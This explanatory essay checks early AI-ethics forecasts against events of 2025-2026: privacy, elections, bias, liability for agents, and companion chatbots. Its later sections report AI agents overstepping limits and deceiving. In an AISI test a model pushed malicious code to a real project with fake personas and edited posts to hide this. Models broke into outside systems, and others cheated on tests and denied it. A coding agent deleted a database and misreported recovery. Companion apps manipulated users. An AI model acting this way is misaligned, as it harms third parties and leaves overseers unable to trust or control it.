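Weidinger and colleagues expected models to infer facts that people had not disclosed. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues showed that language models can link pseudonymous online profiles to the people behind them. In one test, the models found up to 68 percent of the matches, with 90 percent of their guesses correct. There is little evidence so far that anyone has done this to cause harm.

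The taxonomy also predicted that people would confide in chatbots and that companies would exploit what they learned. Since December 2025, Meta has in most countries used conversations with its main AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show people.

Another prediction was that people would trust a chatbot too much because it seemed human. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases in which someone had relied on material that an AI had invented, often citations of judgments that don't exist. The lawyers who did this were probably misled by fluent, professional-looking text rather than by feeling that they were talking to a person. The lawsuit against Character.AI is a better example of someone trusting a chatbot because it seemed human.

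Evidence of manipulation comes mostly from experiments. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The models changed people's opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. It is much harder to find out how often people use chatbots to manipulate others outside experiments.

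**Work and money.** The evidence on the predictions about jobs is mixed. In August 2025 three Stanford economists reported that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Others have questioned whether AI caused the decline. Weidinger and colleagues also feared that customer service work would become faster and more monotonous. But a study of about 5,000 support agents, published in 2025, found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced agents most and that customers became more polite.

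The forecast for creative work was more accurate. It was that models might harm artists by producing substitutes for their work without infringing copyright. In a Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 39 percent of British novelists said that generative AI had already reduced their income. These losses are self-reported, and novelists' incomes vary for many reasons. Earlier that year, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but he wrote that large numbers of machine-written books could seriously damage the market for human-written ones.

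The last prediction was that poorer people would benefit less from the technology. Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries used AI in late 2025, compared with 14 percent elsewhere.

| Anticipated risk | Best evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring private facts about people | Models identified the owners of pseudonymous profiles in tests | Open |
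| Help with malicious code | Criminal groups refined their malware with ChatGPT | Came about |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Romance and recovery scams, probably run from Cambodia | Came about |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | A Chinese police campaign, and training data for an automated censor | Came about, though the savings are unknown |
| Overreliance on systems that seem human | Invented material in several hundred court cases | Came about in another form |
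| Exploiting trust to get private information | Meta's use of conversations to choose advertisements | Came about |
| Nudging, deception and manipulation | Changed political opinions in large experiments | Open |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Fewer young workers in exposed occupations, for disputed reasons | Open |
| Undermining creative work | Novelists' reports of lost income | Came about |
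| Unequal access to the benefits | Much lower use of AI in poorer countries | Came about |

Seven of the ten predictions came true, one of them in a different form, and none is a false alarm. That is a much better record than ETICA's, but some of the predictions were easy. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that almost every new technology benefits people unequally. Most of the predictions are also worded as things that "may" happen, with no frequency given, so a few documented cases are enough to confirm them.

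The improvement on ETICA is clearest for creative work, where Weidinger and colleagues could reason from a crude prototype that ETICA lacked. They could cite stories that GPT-2 had produced in the style of Neil Gaiman.

The taxonomy left out systems that combine language with pictures, harms that arise during training, and particular applications such as chatbots for psychotherapy. Since then, people have made fake sexual images of women and girls on a large scale, companies have copied millions of books to train their models, and many users have used general chatbots as therapists. Weidinger and colleagues stated the taxonomy's limits openly, so none of this counts as a failed prediction. But an official who took the taxonomy for a complete list would have been unprepared for some of the worst harms.

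### Elections

In 2023 many people expected AI to disrupt elections the following year, when countries with about half the world's population were due to vote. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the American elections would be a mess because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI content. In a poll that autumn, 58 percent of American adults thought AI would increase the spread of false information during the campaign.

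Lazar's example of the premature predictions about language models and democracy is a 2023 article by Sarah Kreps, who had also worked on the GPT-2 tests, and Douglas Kriner. This is unfair to them. They wrote that AI threatened representation, accountability and trust, but they also suggested safeguards and had some evidence. In an earlier experiment, they had emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators, who answered messages written by GPT-3 almost as often as those written by students.

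The predicted surge of AI misinformation did not occur in the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 fake or misleading AI items that went viral during the British general election, and 11 during the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than one percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them, including some in which candidates translated their own speeches.

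Some people did try to use AI to mislead voters. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But the authorities soon traced the call to the political consultant who had arranged it, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

Twenty technology companies promised in February 2024 to act against deceptive election content, and in the month before the American vote ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of leading politicians. These precautions probably prevented some fakes, but they cannot explain why fakes were generally absent, because anyone could still use image and voice generators that had no such restrictions. Felix Simon, Keegan McBride and Sacha Altay gave a better explanation in September 2024, which is that it is hard to change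 many people's votes and most people see little of the false content that already exists. Ordinary editing tools were also good enough for most people who wanted to deceive voters.

The prediction that synthetic content would overwhelm the 2024 elections was therefore wrong. The more modest warning, that voters would stop believing genuine recordings, could still be right, because counting viral fakes doesn't measure whether they have.

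Later evidence gives some reason to keep worrying, though more about chatbots' conversations with voters than about fake recordings. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won easily. Two months later, a study in *Nature* reported that a short conversation with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and that similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do that. It is too early for careful studies of the American midterm elections of November 2026.

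### Did early warnings reduce discrimination?

The election warnings failed because the danger was smaller than people thought. Lazar argues that warnings about biased algorithms look exaggerated for a different reason, which is that they worked. If he is right, they are an example of a self-defeating prediction and one of the best arguments for anticipatory ethics. His reasoning runs as follows:

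1. Careless use of machine learning to make decisions about people risks discriminating against disadvantaged minorities.
2. The harm so far has been less severe than a reader of the research might reasonably have feared.
3. Researchers demonstrated the biases, proposed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix.
4. Their work is therefore an important reason why the harm was limited.

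His examples are Google's photo-labelling software, Google's early search results about Black girls, and facial recognition that was less accurate for some groups. He says that in each case researchers found the fault early and the companies corrected or improved the product.

The second step is doubtful. Lazar gives no figure for the harm people feared or the harm that happened, and some of the harm that happened may be as hard to see as the bias against the landlord's rejected applicants. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a measure of need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 18 to 47 percent. Similar programs were applied to about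 200 million people a year, and most of those affected could not have known that they were.

Even if the harm was smaller than feared, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Companies might have fixed the faults anyway because inaccurate products sell badly, or they might have adopted the technology more slowly than researchers expected. There is also evidence that the warnings had limited reach. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3, released in 2020, completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" 23 percent of the time.

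Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, comes closest to a comparison. They tested how well programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of African and European members of parliament. The programs made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

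Later that year Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies that the first study had not named. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had fallen from 21 to 2 percent, IBM's from 35 to 17 and Face++'s from 35 to 4. Amazon's was 31 percent, and that of Kairos, a smaller company, was 23. This suggests that public criticism made the named companies improve and had much less effect on their competitors, but the companies may have differed in other ways, and there are no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos. Lower error rates on a set of photographs also don't show that fewer people were harmed.

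In Gender Shades, however, Buolamwini and Gebru audited products that companies were already selling, so they found a fault that customers could already have encountered rather than anticipating one. Google's photo labels and search results had likewise offended users before anyone corrected them. Lazar partly concedes this when he writes that researchers intervened "ex ante (or at least early)", but the difference matters because an audit requires a finished product.

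The history of algorithmic bias suggests that detection was more effective than prediction. Friedman and Nissenbaum described the general problem in 1996, but two decades later large companies were still selling programs with the same kind of fault. Gender Shades named the companies and measured their programs' errors, and the companies released improved versions within about a year.

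## Responsibility and misconduct of software agents, foreseen from 2011 to 2023

Deborah Johnson, who taught engineering ethics at the University of Virginia, asked who would be accountable for what software agents do long before language models could act as agents. Her chapter *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* (2011) is a case study of computer systems that make financial decisions, run transport or carry out military tasks with little human control. Some of these systems were bound to go wrong, and the law had so far dealt with software failures only minimally or indirectly. Johnson suggested predicting how courts would assign liability, because engineers who had considered the question might design their systems differently.

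She thought this could help even if the forecast turned out wrong. This defence of anticipatory ethics is unusual because it makes accuracy matter less, and it holds for some measures. A log of what an agent did, for example, is useful whoever is taken to court. But engineers who wrongly expect courts to blame users might add an approval button mainly to shift blame onto them, and the forecast would then have left users worse off.

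### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a problem raised by machines that learn while in use. We normally hold people responsible only for things they can control, but such a machine changes the rules it acts by, so neither its maker nor its owner can fully control or predict it. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) quotes Matthias's conclusion that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Three years after Matthias, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, decided that none of them could fairly bear the blame, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

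Several philosophers replied that control is not essential to responsibility. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for harm it could not have prevented. Others argued that answering for one's products is part of being an engineer.

Johnson objected to the argument's view of technology. She argued that a gap would appear only if people released machines that nobody understands or controls and also accepted that nobody answers for what those machines do. The first decision does not commit them to the second. Being accountable means owing an explanation to people who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Societies set up such relationships through law and custom, and no technical fact about a machine can abolish them. She also worried that treating the gap as inevitable would make people comfortable with it.

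Her reply shows that someone can always be made to explain and pay, but it doesn't address the part of Matthias's worry that concerns fairness. A company may owe compensation for an accident even if nobody deserves blame for it. It is also hard to call the result a human choice when hundreds of companies each release a product and none of them decides how the whole should work.

Johnson's position is too vague to judge as a forecast and is better read as advice. She left open whether people would one day hold manufacturers accountable, divide accountability among several parties, expect robots to explain themselves, or accept that nobody is responsible.

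### Advice for people who build agents

Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, set out that advice as four principles. Merel Noorman was a researcher in Amsterdam. A longer version, Johnson and Noorman's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), explains the reasons:

- People should think of an agent as a sociotechnical system, meaning the software together with the people and customs it depends on. A hospital robot needs engineers who test it, managers who check that it suits the hospital's procedures, and trained operators.
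- Designers should settle responsibility early. A recorder built into a self-driving car, for instance, helps investigators to establish afterwards who caused an accident.
- Anyone who calls an agent autonomous should specify in what respect. A drone that can land by itself does not necessarily choose its own targets.
- Responsibility should be understood as a set of practices, such as training, contracts, professional codes and court procedures, through which people learn what others expect of them and what will happen if they fail.

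Behind all four is the principle that responsibility for agents stays with human beings.

### The airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

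Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and found the suggestion remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

A large company tried to make software answerable for itself, as Johnson had feared someone would, and it lost. The tribunal applied negligent misrepresentation, an old rule that covers careless statements by human staff. Johnson and Noorman wanted people to extend existing practices of this kind. But the case was easy, because one company owned the website, the chatbot and the policy, and the customer had kept a screenshot. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only answered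 a question, and could not buy, sign or send anything.

### Liability law in late 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's carelessness had caused an AI system to harm them. The Commission dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims will have to rely largely on a revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless, and a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A maker that still controls a product, for example through updates, can be liable for what the product becomes,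 which answers Matthias fairly directly.

The directive also has large gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they did not use for work. Someone in Moffatt's position, who had lost only money, could not claim under it, and neither could a company whose servers an agent had broken into. Both would have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

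The United States has no federal liability law for AI agents, so courts mostly apply state law on negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule closely matches Johnson and Noorman's general principle, though there is no evidence that the legislators got it from them. The statute does not specify who should pay, so the developer, seller and user can still blame one another. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against Character.AI go forward on the basis that its chatbot app was a product. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether it was defective.

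### Measuring agency

Johnson asked who would answer for agents. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, asked what agents would do. The 22 researchers presented their work in June 2023, when AutoGPT, a program that called a language model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, was a few months old and often got stuck. They did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they named four features that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

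- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human being in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

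Someone who uses a search engine to review the literature on a subject has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the summary. A system that could do the review given only the name of the subject would have more agency than the search engine. A factory robot may run for months without an operator and still have little agency, since it only repeats movements that people have specified.

Underspecification is what made the landlord's order to reduce the unpaid rent hard to assess with Brey's method.

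Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to dispute Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's 2017 claim that designers control how their computational products behave. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Johnson and Noorman had already accepted in 2014 that people would be unable to control agents directly or predict them fully, and Chan and colleagues insist that an agent's agency does not reduce people's responsibility.

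The two papers differ in emphasis, and on this point the later one was the better guide. Johnson stressed that nobody was obliged to build highly autonomous agents, and cited a US defence report that favoured machines which support human decisions. Chan and colleagues listed reasons people would build them anyway: agents that need less supervision are cheaper to use, armies fear falling behind, researchers want prestige, and hardly any law prevented it in 2023. They expected developers to overcome the remaining technical barriers, or to ignore them under pressure to deploy.

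### The harms they expected

Systemic, delayed harms build up from many small decisions, none of which looks important when the system makes it. Chan and colleagues pointed to evidence that a single rent-setting program had helped raise rents across the United States. They also worried about recommendation systems trained to keep people watching for months, because such a system can score better by changing what its users want.

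They expected agents to weaken people's collective control over their own affairs. Governments and companies might hand agents one decision after another until nobody understood the overall plan, or power might concentrate among the developers, investors and executives who run the technology.

Chan and colleagues' last category, "harms yet to be identified", is too open-ended to be proved wrong, but they described two mechanisms under it. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The other is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as money or influence, which are useful for achieving other goals. They warned that a system might manipulate or threaten people to gain power over them, even without malicious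 instructions.

They acknowledged that their evidence for this was thin. In a 2022 experiment, language models with more of a certain kind of training were more likely to state that they wanted wealth or did not want people to switch them off. Such statements are weak evidence that the models would pursue these goals.

### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after companies release them. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could solve a security challenge in a simulated computer network. It ran the challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute stopped the tests within an hour, then reviewed the records of every run.

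AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the internet, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It had looked up the volunteers and staff who maintain the project, and it used the accounts of several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm,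 but it thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led it to conclude that there was no permitted solution, but it also behaved this way in some runs without the error.

A mistaken belief that the situation was a simulation does not explain the model's conduct well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute by recreating the situation with simulated targets. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the people were part of the exercise, but the grounds it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack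 would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar but weaker results.

### Who answered for it

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", while most headlines described the model as the attacker. Johnson and Noorman would have preferred Willison's version because it draws attention to the people involved, and AISI partly accepted it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as is common in such tests. It admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

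AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, what had happened and helped it remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had approached. AISI also contacted the other people affected. It published its account a week after the discovery, made plans to seek an outside review, and began restricting internet access in its tests. In October AISI wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

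Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. By October the company was more direct, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This mostly meets Johnson's definition of accountability. Two organisations owed an explanation and gave one publicly, but they faced few consequences beyond damage to their reputations. AISI's account mentions no compensation for the maintainer, who had to deal with a group of fictitious people.

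Criminal law would probably not have helped. In Britain, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they know that the access is unauthorised. A researcher who starts a test without expecting it to reach outsiders lacks that knowledge, and a model cannot stand trial. In 2007, Nordmann treated criminal law for machines as a premature subject, but Matthias's gap now seems to exist for offences that depend on what somebody knew. Johnson could fairly reply that Parliament could make it a crime to run an agent recklessly.

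An incident in February 2026 shows a different kind of gap. An agent offered code to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, and a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it because the project wanted human contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character. Its owner later came forward anonymously, and it is uncertain how far the owner had encouraged this behavior. Someone was clearly in a position to answer for the agent, but Shambaugh could not find out who. Matthias and Johnson both wrote as if the people behind a machine would be known.

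### The planned European investigations

The European Union's response concerns other incidents from the same summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these three cases from the British test, where the internet access was deliberate. In Anthropic's cases, an outside partner had built the test and connected it to the internet by mistake, while the instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access.

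Even finding out what had happened was difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed another set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A developer can answer only for conduct it knows about, and in this case nobody had noticed for half a year. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to "recklessness" in its models, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to conduct its own investigation.

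The EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, sent both companies formal requests for information in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient. Euronews first reported the inquiry in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

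Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover either company's tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest at the stage when Johnson and Noorman wanted people to settle responsibility. One reason for the exemption is that heavy duties on testing might lead companies to test less. But lawmakers seem to have assumed that research stays in the laboratory, and four of these incidents, plus the one at Hugging Face, began as tests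 and reached other people's computers.

### Foreseen in kind and in detail

The British test supports the warning about manipulation. Mythos 5 deceived a person to put pressure on them, as a step towards a goal, without being instructed to. It had all four features to a high degree: it was given little instruction about means, acted directly on the world, pursued a fixed goal and planned over many steps. The best evidence in 2023 had been what models stated about themselves, but by 2026 there were records of what they did.

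Reward hacking is common too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Of the predictions, this was the most likely to come true, because researchers had been collecting examples for years. Chan and colleagues also warned that reward hacking in finance, health care or law could have extremely bad results, but there is no well-documented case of such results yet.

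Predictions of slower harms are harder to score. RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025 and accepted limits on its use of landlords' private data. However, its software was in use before the paper appeared and is barely an agent. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister for public procurement. This was closer to publicity than to a transfer of power, because the decree made the prime minister responsible for Diella.

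| Expected harm | In kind | In detail |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation that nobody ordered | Came about | The setting and the victims were not foreseen |
| Reward hacking | Came about | The method was well known; denial afterwards was not mentioned |
| Systemic, delayed harm from agents | Open | Too early to compare |
| Decisions passing from people to agents | Open | Too early to compare |
| Power concentrating among developers | Came about, but was already visible in 2023 | No particular company or route named |

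Chan and colleagues were worried about agents in banks, hospitals and armies, but the clearest case began in a government safety test. Its target was a maintainer who had no connection with the test and had not consented to anything. They had recommended small experiments and simulations to look for harm before deployment, without considering that an experiment might itself reach outsiders. These details matter because they would have helped people choose precautions. A reader who took the paper seriously in 2023 would have had good reason to test agents for manipulation, but no particular reason to disconnect the test from the internet first.

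They also said little about plain mistakes, which they treated as separate from agency. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. The harm came from an error, not scheming, and the agent had enough direct access for the error to take effect before anybody could stop it.

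## Two assessments of AI assistants from 2024

Chan and colleagues wrote mostly about what agents might do to society. Two assessments from April 2024 focus more on an agent's users, and on what happens when someone turns to software every day for advice, company and help with errands. Companion chatbots already existed then, but nobody could buy an assistant that reliably ran errands on the internet.

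### What Google's researchers expected

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. An assistant that does its job badly still counts as one, because the definition is based on function rather than ability. Of the report's 57 authors, 52 listed an affiliation with Google or its unit Jigsaw.

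They call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because much of the technology did not exist yet, and sociotechnical because they studied the software together with its users and the society around them. Groups of specialists each took a subject, such as trust or privacy, and reasoned from research on existing chatbots and from fields such as psychology and economics. They admit that a report written mainly by experts will have blind spots, and that experiments and wider public involvement would have improved it.

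"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" mainly argues that an assistant has to serve the user, the developer and society, and is misaligned if it favours one of them too much. An assistant that keeps a lonely user talking to sell him a subscription favours the developer. One that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later favours the user over the restaurants and other diners.

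Their main predictions were:

- Assistants may manipulate users for the benefit of developers or others, for instance by exploiting anxiety or low self-esteem.
- Human-like features may convince people that an assistant has feelings, which makes those people easier to influence.
- People may come to depend on an assistant, emotionally or for practical tasks, and suffer if the developer changes or withdraws it. Developers may also make assistants flattering, because users like relationships without friction.
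- People may trust an assistant with tasks it cannot do safely, or assume that it serves only their interests.
- Assistants will hold sensitive information, which attackers could extract by hiding instructions in an email.
- People without a good assistant may fall further behind those who have one.
- Assistants working for different people may produce a worse result for everyone, put pressure on third parties, or set off runaway processes like a flash crash on a stock market.

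### Companions, guardians and intermediaries

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) looked five to ten years ahead and considered three jobs that an agent built on a language model might do. He was already reasoning within the technological horizon that he later proposed.

A companion simulates a friend who remembers everything. If it runs on a company's servers, he argued, it is as if the company were holding the user's beloved pet hostage. The company can also change the companion's personality by rewriting its instructions. He imagined a right-wing billionaire buying the company and having every companion nudge its user towards conservative views. He left open whether companions would strengthen or weaken friendships between people.

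An attention guardian chooses what its user sees online. Current systems do this by tracking what people click on, and they belong to companies that profit from keeping people on the site. An agent could instead ask its user what they want to see and why. Lazar hoped such agents would weaken the big platforms, though he expected the platforms to keep them off their sites.

A universal intermediary operates all of a person's digital technology, so the person only has to say what they want. Whoever controls the intermediary would have extraordinary power over its users. But if people could run capable agents on their own computers, they might escape the control of private companies altogether. The main obstacle he saw was prompt injection, a weakness that lets a stranger give an agent instructions by putting them in a message the agent reads.

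He discussed these jobs in the order in which he expected them to become widespread.

### What companies have deployed

The AI Agent Index, a database, is the best public record of agents on the market. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used Chan and colleagues' four features of agency to select the 67 systems in *The AI Agent Index*, all available at the end of 2024. A year later, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered 30 prominent agents in more depth in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

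Thirteen of the 30 agents automate work for businesses, 12 are chat applications that can also use tools, and five operate a web browser. So the intermediary now exists, at least in an early form, but the attention guardian does not. The index leaves out specialised agents, which might include a guardian, but the closest well-known products come from the platforms themselves. In December 2025, for example, Instagram began letting people see and edit the topics its system has inferred they like. Lazar has been wrong about the order so far, although the period his prediction covers runs to at least 2029.

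The largest group in the index also shows a gap in both assessments, which are mostly about a single user and their assistant. An agent that sorts job applications or answers complaints works for a company, and the people it affects never chose to use it.

Gabriel and colleagues recommended that assistants always identify themselves as AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of doing so by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Six agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can verify where they come from.

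Information about safety is just as scarce. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no known outside testing. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. In the first edition, 13 of 67 systems had a published safety policy, and six had reported outside safety evaluations. These figures do not establish a trend, because the two editions selected agents differently and companies may run tests they never publish.

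### Whether people come to depend on companions

Controlled studies of companions are less alarming than newspaper reports. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to chat by text or in one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. People who chatted more each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to chat, so the loneliness may have come first. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the experiment could not compare them with people who had none.

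Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano made that comparison by assigning 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. They found no significant difference in the participants' social health. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

Three weeks may be too short for a friendship to displace other friendships. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. Through this chain, someone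 whose early use was one standard deviation above average had later well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower. The second survey measured use, time with people and well-being at once, so it cannot establish which changed first. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harm in relationships with AI companions, was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else.

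Even if the average effect is small, a small share of users may be seriously harmed, and that share can amount to many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

Courts have received some of the worst cases but decided almost nothing. Moen (2026) reviewed court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published by an app maker, and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. A Florida mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death ended that month under a wider settlement with many families. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Two days later Tech Justice Law, which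 represents families, announced three more suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in these suits are allegations, and the settlements leave the earlier ones untested in court.

The prediction of emotional dependence has therefore come true, though for a small share of users. It was partly an observation, since Gabriel and colleagues could already cite cases of people who had become deeply attached to chatbots.

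The evidence that developers exploit this attachment is firmer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages. Some messages made the user feel guilty, and others described the character physically holding the user back. The messages significantly increased how long people stayed. This is very close to what Google's researchers predicted, because the user wants to leave and the developer gains if they stay.

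### When the developer changes the companion

Replika, another companion service, had already upset many of its users in 2023 by restricting erotic role play and changing the underlying model. OpenAI caused a similar reaction on a larger scale in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model many people found warm, with GPT-5. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. The restoration supports Lazar's comparison with a hostage fairly well, since users had to pay to regain access.

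Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributes the company's troubles to weak revenue as well as lawsuits. American law lets a company keep operating during this kind of bankruptcy, so users have not necessarily lost their characters. But Gabriel and colleagues had advised developers to study how people depend on a product and to plan for its closure. A company is least able to do this when it has run out of money.

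Lazar's scenario of a billionaire influencing people through their AI companions has only partly come true. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. One person can therefore alter what a chatbot tells millions of people, as Lazar expected. But he feared subtle persuasion by a trusted companion, and Grok's remarks were so conspicuous that users noticed at once. There is no good evidence yet of subtle persuasion of this kind.

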